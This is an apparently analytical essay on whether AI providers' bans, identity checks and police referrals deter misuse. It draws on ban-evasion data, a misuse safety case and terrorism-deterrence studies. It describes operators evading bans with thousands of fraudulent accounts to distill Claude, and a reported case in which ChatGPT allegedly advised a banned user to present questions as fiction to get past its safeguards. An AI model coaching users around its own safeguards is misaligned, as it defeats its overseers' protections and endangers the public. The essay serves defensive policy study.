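The severity of a ban depends on who is banned. A small company that has built its product on one model could lose its business, while a criminal who rented access from a reseller loses only a login.

### The price of another account

For a user who can get a new account, the penalty is roughly

cost of a ban = price of a new account + (days without access × value of a day's access)

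Suppose replacing a banned account costs the user 10, the finished project is worth 100 and the user needs 20 useful answers. If each request has a 5% chance of bringing a ban instead of an answer, and the user can continue the same work from a new account, they should expect about one ban (20 × 0.05/0.95 = 1.05). The total penalty is then about 11, so the project is still worthwhile. To make it unprofitable, the provider would have to raise the chance of a ban above one in three per request, or raise the cost of replacing an account from 10 to more than 95.

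A large operation can replace banned accounts very easily. Anthropic describes a campaign by people affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba to distill Claude, which means training another AI model on its answers. Because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, the operators used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and routed their traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the operators quickly shifted to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

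At its peak the campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If each account had cost $20 to set up and had been banned after a single day, replacing it would have added only about two cents to the cost of each exchange.

A lone attacker has no second pool of accounts, but needs only one replacement, and resellers serve small customers too.

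Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days. It also tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up on Fable after the safeguards made its answers poor, which is a form of denial. But its employees then switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

### What banned people do next

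The best data on people who return after a ban come from Wikipedia, where anyone can open an account without giving personal details. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) identified 8,551 cases in which moderators banned an account, the same person opened another, and moderators banned that one too.

| | First account | Replacement account |
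|---|---|---|
| Median time active | 18 days | 3.5 days |
| Median number of edits | 15 | 6 |

The median gap between the ban and the new account was a little under five days. The new accounts usually didn't last as long as the originals, so the ban hindered these people somewhat, but 31.8% of the new accounts lasted longer. Their owners had often become more careful. They swore slightly less than before and chose usernames less like their old ones than unsuccessful evaders did.

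These figures probably make evasion look harder than it is, because the sample leaves out anyone moderators didn't catch a second time. Niverthi and colleagues cite a figure from the discussion site Reddit that its moderators identify only 10% of evaders. The sample also leaves out people who returned and behaved well, whom the ban may have deterred from misbehaving again.

Vandals who came back after a ban differed from other vandals from the start. Other malicious accounts were active for a median of four hours before their ban and made three edits. Bans may therefore remove casual offenders while persistent ones return, which is the opposite of what preventing serious harm requires.

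Research on social media gives little reason to think that fear of a ban changes people's behavior much. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026) studied Twitter's measures against false health claims, including account suspensions. Most of the measures had lasting effects on automated accounts, but they may not have deterred human users significantly. That pattern would make sense if suspensions work mainly by removing accounts, although the threat of suspension can also deter the people who run automated accounts.

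When Reddit closed many hostile communities at once, 15.6% of the affected users left the site, and those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, according to *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024). About 5% became much more toxic. Reddit closed the users' communities, not their accounts, so the result is only a rough guide to the effects of closing someone's account.

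### Raising the price

Providers can make accounts harder to replace by checking who is opening them. When Anthropic sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

An identity check raises the price of a new account and lets the provider know whom to report. In the earlier invented example, doubling the share of malicious cases that the provider can tie to a real person would raise the chance of a personal consequence from 2.7% to 5.4%. Certainty and severity would both rise, at least for people who could not borrow or forge an identity.

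A ban is also more severe when companies share it. If three providers offer similar models, a user banned by one can switch to another with little trouble, unless all three honour the ban. Anthropic shares findings with other AI companies, though it does not describe a common list of banned people. With such a list, one company's mistake could shut an innocent biologist out of every leading model. The list also would not keep banned people from using open-weight models, which need no account.

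### How a safety case counts a ban

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could estimate what its safeguards achieve, including bans. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a chosen level. This one concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The annual risk is

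R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) describes how much time different attackers are willing to spend. The time-cost curve, p(t), gives the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers.

The developer needs three time-cost curves: one for a world without the AI assistant, one for an assistant without safeguards and one for an assistant with them. Safeguards stretch the curve, because an attacker must spend extra time, E(r), to get r requests past them:

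p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker would make two requests per day without safeguards (Q = 2), and getting past the safeguards adds 0.75 days to each request. In 60 days, the attacker gets 48 answers instead of 120, which gives the same chance of success as 24 days with an unprotected assistant.

This calculation counts a ban as lost time. In the main test, hired testers try to get around the safeguards but keep their accounts. Whenever the system would have banned them, the developer tells them so and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If that takes five days and an attacker needs six new accounts, bans add 30 days to E(r).

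This is a sensible way to model the loss of a replaceable account, but it leaves out whether people are deterred from trying at all. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts a year and use the same distribution of attackers' patience with and without safeguards. Some attackers in the model run out of time before they succeed, but none are put off by fear of the police, even though the hypothetical developer reports the worst cases. The fixed number can also make the risk look too low, since an unprotected assistant might tempt people who would not otherwise have tried.

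Clymer and colleagues define uplift, the added risk from releasing the assistant, as the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Their Equation 2, for the risk with no assistant, appears to contain a mistake, because it uses the curve for the unprotected assistant instead of the no-assistant curve that the text defines for this purpose. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, a success kills 1,000 people, and the average chance of success is 1% with no assistant, 5% with an unprotected one and 2% with a protected one. The uplift is 200 − 100 = 100 deaths a year, but using the equation as printed would give 200 − 500 = −300. The result could never be positive, because safeguards only slow attackers down.

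Deterrence could enter the model if a fell as perceived risk rose. The following extension is not in the published safety case. Let s be the share of would-be attackers whom the fear of being caught keeps away from the assistant, and let g be the share of those people who abandon the attack altogether. The rest carry on without the assistant. If P_post and P_none are the average chances of success with the protected assistant and with none, then

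R = a × D × [(1 − s) × P_post + s × (1 − g) × P_none]

Suppose fear of punishment keeps 30% of would-be misusers from using the assistant. The expected toll falls from 200 deaths a year to 140 if they all abandon their plans, but only to 170 if they all carry on without it.

Even 140 may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the people who give up were as likely to succeed as the rest. If their chance of success was only 0.5%, the other 70% must average about 2.6% for the overall rate to be 2%, and the toll falls only from 200 to 185 when the first group gives up. Without a measurement of s for people planning mass-casualty attacks, a cautious developer has good reason to set it to zero.

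### How often providers call the police

A visit from the police is much harder to ignore than a ban. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Its October 30 post also did not break the referrals down by type of case, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

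OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so the chance that a random user is referred to police is tiny. The chance for a would-be attacker is unknown, for the same reason that Anthropic's count of banned hackers does not reveal its detection rate. Staffing probably limits referrals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

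Companies report far more often when the offence is easier to define. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material, in the first half of 2026. That is about 300 times the quarterly rate of police referrals. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and software can recognise known images, but there is no comparable list of known murder plots to check conversations against.

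Users also have reason to fear that police will ask the provider for their data. In the same six months, governments made 794 requests to OpenAI for user data, including 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. If the police already suspect someone for other reasons, that person's old conversations may help convict them. This raises the chance of conviction after an arrest, but criminologists have little evidence that a higher chance of conviction at that stage deters crime.

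### From a report to a sentence

At least one report by a provider has led to a court outcome similar to a conviction. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, describes the case. In March 2026 a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a recent break-up, and his messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff, whose officers checked on the woman and arrested him the same month. She had kept screenshots of harassing messages he had sent her directly.

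Prosecutors charged him with three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. In August he pleaded guilty to all three under a deal that spared him prison and a felony conviction. He received eight years of probation, as IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026) also reports.

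The case shows that the actual penalty can be far below the maximum. Someone who reads about it may conclude that OpenAI reports people, which raises the perceived certainty of punishment, and that courts can be lenient, which lowers its perceived severity. Even so, the arrest and years of supervision were far worse for the man than a closed account would have been. His case and that of the Florida woman who was arrested after Anthropic reported her in September both concerned threats of ordinary violence, so neither shows how courts would treat someone who had asked for help with a pathogen.

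The law on biological weapons is already about as severe as it can be. Under section 175 of the US federal criminal code, anyone who develops or acquires a biological agent for use as a weapon faces up to life in prison, as does anyone who attempts, threatens or conspires to do so. Asking a chatbot a few questions would rarely count as an attempt, though, because American courts generally require both intent and a substantial step toward the crime. A referral to police at that stage might lead to an interview or surveillance long before prosecutors had a case.

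### A ban without a referral

DW reports that on February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) explained why the company had banned the attacker's account without telling the police. An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025, and reviewers considered both a ban and a referral. They chose only a ban because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the standard for a referral at the time. The attacker used a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote that the company had since loosened its referral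 criteria and would refer the first account if it found it today.

*‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes a Mother Jones article that did not disclose its sources. According to that article, OpenAI closed the shooter's first account after she asked about mass killings at a real shopping mall. On her second account, ChatGPT then reportedly advised her how to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on the article. The provincial government, survivors and witnesses are suing the company, and the police investigation was still under way in September.

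In June 2025, detection and every later step up to the ban worked, and OpenAI identified a dangerous user. The ban failed both as a penalty and as incapacitation because she could replace the account. It may even have left OpenAI with less information, since the company then lost track of her. A banned user who never hears from the police may also conclude that the company doesn't report such cases to them.

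Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. If it had, it would probably have been because police or relatives stepped in during those eight months, since an attacker who goes on to kill herself is unlikely to fear prison. The case also doesn't show that bans generally fail, because people who lose an account and drop their plans don't make the news.

A lower threshold for referral would catch more future attackers, but it would also send police to more people who wouldn't attack anyone, leaving officers less time for each real threat. If one in 5,000 users banned over violent conversations would go on to attack someone, referring every banned user would send police to 4,999 other people for each attacker, including novelists and teenagers showing off.

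### Leaving people something to lose

Punishing every breach harshly can also make the worst breaches more attractive. The economist George Stigler argued in a 1970 essay on law enforcement that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Penalties should therefore rise with the harm, so that someone who has decided to offend still has a reason to choose the lesser offence. Economists call this marginal deterrence.

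Suppose a user could ask for a forbidden but fairly harmless answer worth 20, or for a dangerous one worth 65, with a 10% chance of being caught either way.

| Penalties | Value of the lesser breach | Value of the serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for the lesser, 600 for the serious | 20 − 10 = 10 | 65 − 60 = 5 |
| 600 for both | 20 − 60 = −40 | 65 − 60 = 5 |

With graduated penalties, the user commits the lesser breach. If the provider raises the penalty for that breach to the maximum, the user switches to the serious one. A penalty of 700 for both would deter the user entirely, so marginal deterrence matters only for people whom the maximum does not stop, who are also the people most likely to attempt mass murder.

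A permanent ban for a first minor breach weakens marginal deterrence, the incentive to avoid more serious breaches. A banned person who opens a new account is already breaking the rules and will lose the account if the provider finds out, whether they ask about cooking or explosives. Only referral to the police could make the dangerous questions riskier. OpenAI has a zero-tolerance policy toward the use of its products to assist violence. The policy is easy to justify for real plans, but it would weaken marginal deterrence if reviewers applied it to idle or ambiguous remarks. If the company also reported every such remark to the police, it would have no harsher response left for real plans.

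A provider can use graduated penalties and still refuse to answer dangerous questions. A classifier can block the first request for help with a pathogen as firmly as the hundredth, since a block only withholds the answer. The provider can then reserve bans for repeated or clearly malicious attempts, and referrals to police for signs of a real plan.

Section 175 draws a similar distinction. Possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification carries up to ten years in prison, compared with up to life for possessing it as a weapon. But the maximum for an attempt is the same as for a finished weapon, so someone who has gone that far has little legal reason to stop. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, gives such a person a defence against the attempt charge if they voluntarily and completely abandon the crime.

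## Whether penalties and policing deter ideologically motivated attackers

Aircraft hijacking is one of the few crimes that let researchers compare terrorists with other offenders, because people with different aims seized planes in the same years. Many wanted only a ransom or a flight to Cuba. Others acted for a cause, like the three Shia Muslims who took over an Air France plane above Beirut in January 1980 to draw attention to the disappearance of an imam. If a higher chance of capture deterred the hijackers who wanted money or transport but did not deter the militants, that would suggest ideologically motivated attackers are harder to deter.

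### Hijackers with and without a cause

Dugan and colleagues compiled data on 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world from 1931 to 2003. They had fuller information on 828 attempts up to 1985 and based their analysis on nearly all of these. About 15% had a terrorist purpose, meaning the hijackers used or threatened illegal force to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear.

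The researchers used a hazard model, which estimates how soon one attempt follows another. In simplified form,

rate of new attempts = baseline rate × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x describes a condition at the time, such as whether a security measure was in force (1 if it was, 0 if not). Each β, or coefficient, measures how strongly that condition affects the rate. A β of 0 means no effect, and a β of −0.69 means the measure halved the rate.

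Two changes raised the certainty of capture. In January 1972, the US government ordered tighter screening of passengers and baggage. In January and February 1973, US airports installed metal detectors, the government required police officers at every passenger checkpoint, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. The 1973 measures came within about a month of each other, so Dugan and colleagues had to treat them as a single change. They measured severity by Cuba's October 1970 decision to make hijacking a crime.

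The table shows the results for the 1973 measures, with the coefficients converted into percentages.

| Hijackings | Attempts | β (standard error) | Change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist | 123 | −0.644 (0.410) | −47% | −76% to +17% |
| Non-terrorist | 700 | −0.996 (0.184) | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| From US airports | 265 | −1.598 (0.371) | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| From other countries | 556 | −0.653 (0.204) | −48% | −65% to −22% |

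The fall in non-terrorist attempts was far too large to be due to chance. The fall in terrorist attempts was not statistically significant, and neither the 1972 order nor the Cuban law significantly reduced them. Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings. They suggested that a terrorist group may care more about publicity and status than about what happens to the hijackers.

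The test of severity is weaker than the test of certainty. After Cuba's new law, the rate of attempts to reach Cuba fell by about 34%, but the law had no clear effect on non-terrorist hijackings as a whole, which leaves little to compare the terrorists with. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that the law may also have worked by making punishment more certain. They estimate that the chance of success for a hijacking to Cuba, which included not being arrested on landing, fell from 86% to 50% after the law.

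### Too few terrorists to tell

The lack of a statistically significant result doesn't show that the 1973 measures had no effect on terrorist hijackings. With only 123 terrorist attempts, the data are compatible with anything from a 76% fall to a 17% rise. The estimate was 1.57 standard errors below zero, narrowly missing the study's threshold of about 1.64. If the measures had cut terrorist hijackings by 40%, a study this imprecise would have detected the fall only about a third of the time.

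The study can't show whether terrorists responded less than other hijackers. The two coefficients differ by 0.78 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. Dugan and colleagues call the difference "only weak support" for the idea that terrorists are harder to deter.

Terrorists may have responded less because of where they boarded planes rather than because of what they believed. Most of the 1973 measures were American, and other countries introduced metal detectors at different times in later years. Terrorists seldom hijacked planes leaving the United States, and the study found only five such cases up to 1985. Hijackings of all kinds from other countries fell by 48%, nearly the same as the 47% estimate for terrorists.

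The results for the 1972 order are another reason for caution. The order applied only to flights from US airports, yet hijacking attempts on those flights roughly doubled afterwards, while attempts elsewhere fell by 40%. The order can hardly have caused both changes. More likely, other things changed around the same time, including the wave of hijackers who copied D. B. Cooper's ransom and parachute jump. Attempts by terrorists fell by an estimated 64% after the order, which again just missed statistical significance.

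The official definition of success, which counts the September 11 hijackings as failures, barely affects these estimates because the model includes both failed and successful attempts and its data end in 1985. The definition matters more for a separate analysis of which hijackings succeeded. In that analysis, terrorists' odds of success were 3.6 times those of comparable hijackers who were not terrorists, and none of the measures clearly reduced terrorists' odds. These figures may understate how often terrorists got what they wanted, since hijackers arrested in front of television cameras may still have won attention for their cause.

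Another official rule could distort the count of attempts. American aviation authorities recorded a hijacking only if the hijacker got past the airline's security gate. An armed man whom police arrested at a metal detector would not appear in the data, although nothing had deterred him. Part of the fall in recorded attempts after 1973 could therefore reflect arrests at security rather than deterrence, and the study does not separate the two.

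*A Situational Model for Distinguishing Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Aerial Hijackings, 1948–2007* (Fahey, LaFree and colleagues, 2011) counted 122 terrorist hijackings among 1,019, and never more than 12 in one year. The yearly numbers of terrorist and non-terrorist hijackings tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.58, which suggests that the two kinds of hijacker had something in common. Better security could produce that pattern, but so could imitation.

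### How many hijackings screening prevented

Landes studied the same period in the United States alone, where there were 124 hijackings from 1968 to 1972 and 11 from 1973 to the autumn of 1976. In 1968 the authorities caught 15% of hijackers within a year, and from 1973 they caught all of them.

Landes used figures up to 1972 to estimate how the number of hijackings in each quarter responded to the chance of capture, the chance of prison after capture and the length of sentences. An increase in any of the three was associated with fewer hijackings. He then projected how many more hijackings would have occurred after 1972 without compulsory screening and with the chance of capture held at its 1972 level. His conclusion gives 41 to 67, but the body of the article gives 41 to 60, which matches his calculations of cost.

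Landes tested whether hijacking was a fad that would have faded anyway, using the number of hijackings abroad to measure the fad's strength. He estimated that a fad half as strong would have led to 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings from 1968 to 1972, while raising the average chance of capture from 45% to 80% would have prevented 68 to 78. American arrests and sentences also had no significant relationship with hijackings abroad, as expected if they mainly deterred people in the United States.

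This is good evidence that certainty can deter people from a dangerous and carefully planned crime. But it provides very little evidence about terrorists, because so few of them hijacked American planes. Most of the hijackers Landes studied wanted to reach a destination or spend a ransom, and capture would have prevented both.

Screening was also expensive. Landes estimated that it cost $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented, not counting passengers' time. An AI company would also have to pay to check everyone in order to stop a few people, although software makes each check much cheaper.

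### Force in Northern Ireland and Israel

Hijackers were scattered individuals and small groups. Governments fighting a long campaign of violence can use stronger measures than metal detectors, and researchers have studied whether those measures reduce attacks.

LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009), in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, examined six British measures against Irish republicans between 1969 and 1992, again with a hazard model. More attacks followed three of the measures and fewer followed one, while two had no clear effect. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the three that preceded more attacks were:

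- internment, or imprisonment without trial;
- a policy of treating jailed suspects from the Irish Republican Army (IRA) as ordinary criminals and relying more on local security forces;
- the killing of three IRA members by British soldiers in Gibraltar.

The exception was Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops. As with police patrols, this result is consistent with deterrence by denial as well as fear of punishment. The study covers only six measures, and Britain introduced each during a changing conflict, so other events could have affected the number of attacks that followed.

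In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) studied Israeli government actions from 1987 to 2004 rather than relying on a handful of dates. They used software to search 243,448 Reuters news reports for these actions and had assistants check the results. They graded each action on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force. They then compared the number of actions in each month with the number of Palestinian attacks on Israelis in the next month, taking account of attacks in the previous four months.

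Repressive actions, which ranged from curfews and arrests to missile strikes, did not significantly reduce attacks in any period. During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, each extra repressive action was associated with about 2% more attacks the following month (coefficient +0.021). There were nearly eight attacks in an average month, so ten extra repressive actions would correspond to almost two more attacks. Each conciliatory action, such as lifting a curfew or meeting for talks, was associated with about 5% fewer attacks (coefficient −0.054).

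These figures don't prove that repression caused the attacks. A government that learns of a coming wave of violence may raid more houses beforehand, and some of the attacks will happen anyway. Controlling for past attacks doesn't remove this problem, because the government can also act on secret intelligence about planned ones.

The relationship between conciliation and violence was also less simple before 2000. In the calmer years after the 1993 Oslo agreement, attacks rose with the number of conciliatory actions up to about 12 a month, then began to fall. By the study's coefficients, attacks would drop below the level expected with no conciliation only at about 25 actions a month, and the monthly average was ten. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that a few gestures may have looked insincere or encouraged militants to press for more.

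Dugan and Chenoweth expected repression to do the most harm when it targeted Palestinians in general. During the Second Intifada, the coefficient for these indiscriminate actions was 0.020 and statistically significant, while the coefficient for actions against suspected militants was 0.021 and not significant. The two estimates are nearly the same, but the second is less certain because Israel took fewer actions of that kind. The study therefore doesn't show that careful targeting avoids the harm.

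Other research gives some support to targeting. Dugan and Chenoweth cite work by Benmelech and two colleagues, who found that suicide attacks fell after Israel demolished the homes of suicide attackers' families, but rose sharply after demolitions unconnected to an attacker. But harsh measures evidently don't always backfire, even when they hurt innocent people. Dugan and Chenoweth also cite Lyall's finding that indiscriminate violence in Chechnya reduced insurgent attacks by about 24% over three months.

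### Killing leaders

Targeted killing imposes death, the most severe penalty available to a government, without a trial. *Assessing the Effectiveness of High-Profile Targeted Killings in the “War on Terror”* (Carson, 2017) tested whether ten killings of prominent al-Qaeda figures changed the number or timing of later attacks by the global jihadist movement. Most of the killings had a negligible effect or were followed by more attacks.

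Carson's review of earlier work shows that killing militants can have effects that a count of attacks misses. Hafez and Hatfield found that Israeli killings from 2000 to 2004 had no effect on the rate of Palestinian violence. Wilner found that violence in Afghanistan rose after the killing of Taliban leaders, but suicide bombings fell by more than 30% and a larger share of them failed. Price studied 207 terrorist groups and found that those that lost their leaders were more likely to end.

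A group that loses its most skilled members may therefore carry out more attacks but less competent ones. For crimes that need rare expertise, such as making a biological weapon, the loss of skill could matter more than a rise in simple attacks. But this would be incapacitation, and it would not show whether the remaining members were afraid.

Targeted killings may also be a poor deterrent. Kirchofer argues in *Targeted Killings and Compellence* that they can only compel an opponent to change what it is already doing. Deterrence requires the opponent to believe that it will be left alone if it holds back, and a leader who expects the government to kill him whatever he does has no reason to hold back.

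### Why punishment can backfire

Criminologists use the term "backlash" for a rise in offending after punishment. LaFree (2022) credits terrorism research with encouraging criminologists to look for backlash as well as deterrence. Backlash can outweigh deterrence even when the threat of punishment frightens people. For example, if a wave of raids on a group of 100 militants removes five and scares off ten, but angers 20 other people enough to join, the group grows to 105.

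Researchers have proposed several ways in which punishment and repression could backfire. People who see a punishment as unjust may defy the government that imposed it, and previously peaceful supporters may decide to retaliate. Labelling theorists argue that someone the state treats as a terrorist may come to see himself as one and become more committed. Dugan and Chenoweth also suggest that militant groups may deliberately provoke repression, because a harsh response destroys trust in the government and helps them keep recruiting.

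These explanations are plausible, but studies of attacks mostly can't distinguish between them. A rise in attacks after a raid could come from new recruits, from existing members seeking revenge, or from a group bringing forward attacks it had already planned, which would not increase violence in the long run.

An AI company is unlikely to provoke a backlash by closing one person's account. Backlash becomes more plausible when the company reports people to the police, especially if its mistakes fall mainly on one group. If a classifier treated religious or political language as a warning sign, most of the harmless people whom the police visited might belong to one minority. They would have good reason to feel that the company and the state were targeting their community, and some who might otherwise have reported a real plot might keep quiet.

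### The people around the attacker

Starting from Becker's model, Dugan and Chenoweth argue that punishing a terrorist may have little effect because the benefit of an attack includes progress for the whole movement, while the penalty falls on one person. They conclude that a penalty must affect more than the individual to deter terrorism. Home demolitions do this by making relatives suffer for a crime they did not commit, which is a strong moral objection to demolitions even if they reduce attacks.

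Punishing people who knowingly help an attacker avoids that objection. A financier, equipment supplier or document forger may share the cause but not want to die for it. In the earlier table, a 17% chance of being caught was enough to deter someone who faced a penalty of 500 and had no good alternative. A helper with that much to lose could be easy to deter, even if no penalty would stop the attacker.

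Terrorists often need accomplices. In the data from Fahey and colleagues, 79% of terrorist hijackings involved two or more hijackers, compared with 33% of other hijackings. Terrorist hijackers also used a combination of weapons more often than other hijackers did. The hijackings of September 11, 2001 required flight training, false papers and four teams acting at nearly the same time.

Each helper a plot needs adds to the chance that it will fail. If a plot needs four people besides the attacker, and fear of prison gives each a 20% chance of refusing, all four will agree only 41% of the time. Anyone who refuses may also warn the police. The chance of finding four willing helpers is higher if the group can replace those who refuse or approaches only people whose loyalty it has already tested.

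Terrorist groups also depend on sympathetic communities for money and recruits. Dugan and Chenoweth note that ASALA, an Armenian group, quickly reduced its attacks after it lost the support of Armenians abroad. Governments have also rewarded people for leaving these groups. Italy offered leniency to members of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, who gave information that led to the arrest of others. Spain pardoned imprisoned members of the Basque separatist group ETA who publicly renounced violence. In the earlier model, such offers raise A, the value of the best alternative to offending, which can influence people who don't fear a heavier penalty.

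There is little direct evidence that penalties deter helpers. The hijacking data show that terrorists work in teams, but not that their teammates are easy to frighten, and some were also willing to die. None of the studies measured how many financiers or suppliers refused a request because they feared prison.

AI providers have some influence over this wider circle. A reseller who rents out accounts to make money has more reason than a committed attacker to fear losing access or being reported. A provider could require resellers to identify their customers, and hold the resellers responsible for serious misuse. A researcher who lends a colleague a vetted account for biological work also has reason to fear being caught, because it could damage their career.

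AI could also reduce attackers' need for helpers. An attacker who once had to recruit a chemist or biologist might get part of the same help from a model. The plot would then involve one fewer person who might be deterred by the threat of prison or go to the police. If the attacker works alone, the AI provider's reviewers might be the only other people who could learn of the plan.

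## Attackers who fear failure rather than punishment

Someone who plans to die in an attack has no reason to fear prison, but may still dread an arrest the week before. Deterrence by denial works through that dread. Applied to an AI provider that monitors its users, the argument has four premises:

1. The attacker wants the attack to succeed.
2. If the police learned of the plan early, it would fail.
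3. Asking a monitored model for help makes early discovery more likely.
4. The attacker believes this, and has a better option than taking the risk.

If all four are true, monitoring can deter even someone who doesn't fear prison. Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, cite the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who held that punishment mainly affects an aggressor's estimate of the costs, while denial mainly affects the estimate of the chance of success. By that test, a police visit that would be punishment to a fraudster is denial to a would-be suicide bomber, because it affects the bomber's estimate of whether the attack will succeed.

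### Wanting the attack to work

In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a RAND report for the Pentagon's research agency, Davis and Jenkins (2002) write that terrorists willing to die still dislike operational risk. A foot soldier may give his life willingly, but dying in a failed mission appeals to him much less than dying in a spectacular success. His leaders want to look as if they are winning, which makes them cautious in some ways.

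The main objection, which comes from the same report, is that someone who lives for the action may value the attempt almost as much as the result. The report distinguishes terrorists with practical political goals from those driven by religious commitment or by the action itself, who change their stated aims as needed to keep going. Davis and Jenkins put al-Qaeda's leaders in the second group and concluded that deterrence was "too limiting and too naive" a concept for the war on terrorism. They preferred a broader strategy of influence that included denial.

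Trager and Zagorcheva are more optimistic. They argue that terrorist groups usually choose their tactics to advance their goals, and that deterrence can work without perfect rationality as long as gains and losses influence the decision enough. That seems right for organisations, but less clearly so for a lone attacker in a mental health crisis.

Neither side has much data. A review by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who observed in 2010 that there was little to no empirical evidence that the newer ideas about deterring terrorists worked. It also mentions limited evidence that Israel had deterred Palestinian groups over time.

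### Discovery at the start of a plot

Trager and Zagorcheva advise governments to act early, because a large attack requires a long series of steps. By their account, preparations for September 11 took about five years and included recruitment, financing, visas and flight lessons. At the start of such a project, the chance of success is low, so even a modest risk of discovery can make the project look pointless.

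For example, suppose a plot has five stages, each with a 70% chance of going well. Its chance of success is 17% at the outset and 70% once only the last stage remains. Suppose the attacker could instead carry out a cruder attack, which they value at a tenth of a successful plot. At the outset, a 50% risk of discovery cuts the plot's expected value from 17% to about 8% of the value of success, which is less than the cruder attack is worth. Before the last stage, the same risk cuts it from 70% to 35%, so the attacker carries on.

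An AI provider may be well placed to act early, because people tend to ask questions before they buy or build anything. But an attacker's early questions are the hardest to tell apart from a student's.

Discovering a plot also ends it only if somebody acts on the discovery. OpenAI discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account eight months before the killings, but closing it did not stop her. The threat that matters to an attacker who does not fear punishment is a referral that leads the police to intervene. Even a referral may not end a group's plot if the police find only one member.

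Monitoring may also add little to the risks an attacker already runs. If buying equipment and testing a weapon carry a 50% chance of discovery, an independent 5% chance from using a chatbot raises the total only to 52.5%. The chatbot may also replace something riskier. An attacker who sees a 30% chance of exposure in approaching a human chemist and a 10% chance in asking a chatbot will prefer the chatbot, even if its provider monitors every conversation.

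The last premise, that the attacker has a better option, is the weakest. Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that if a terrorist's motivation is high enough, even a small chance of success and a high chance of punishment will not deter. A person who wants only one thing, and doesn't mind what happens otherwise, should take a 1% chance of it over no chance. Denial can change this person's choice only by making another option more promising, such as a different target, a different method or a later date.

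Trager and Zagorcheva report the view, for example, that the attackers who bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 chose them partly because American buildings in Africa were easier to hit than better-protected ones in the Middle East. They count this as a partial success for defence, since the attackers would probably have been more motivated if they could have reached more valuable targets. But attacks on less valuable targets can still do great harm, and these bombings killed more than 200 people.

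### What different attackers lose by failing

How much risk an attacker will accept depends on what they would lose by failing. In the earlier example, an attacker who valued success at 100 and the next-best option at 30 gave up once the chance of discovery reached 70%. That attacker had nothing to lose except the attack itself. A suicidal person acting alone is in roughly the same position, because they have no comrades to betray and no later plots to protect.

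A group usually has more at stake because discovery can expose its members, money, workshops and other plans. If the group counts that as a loss of 150, it should give up once the chance of discovery reaches 28%, even if none of its members personally fears prison. Organised attackers are therefore easier to deter than their fanaticism suggests, provided they want the organisation to survive.

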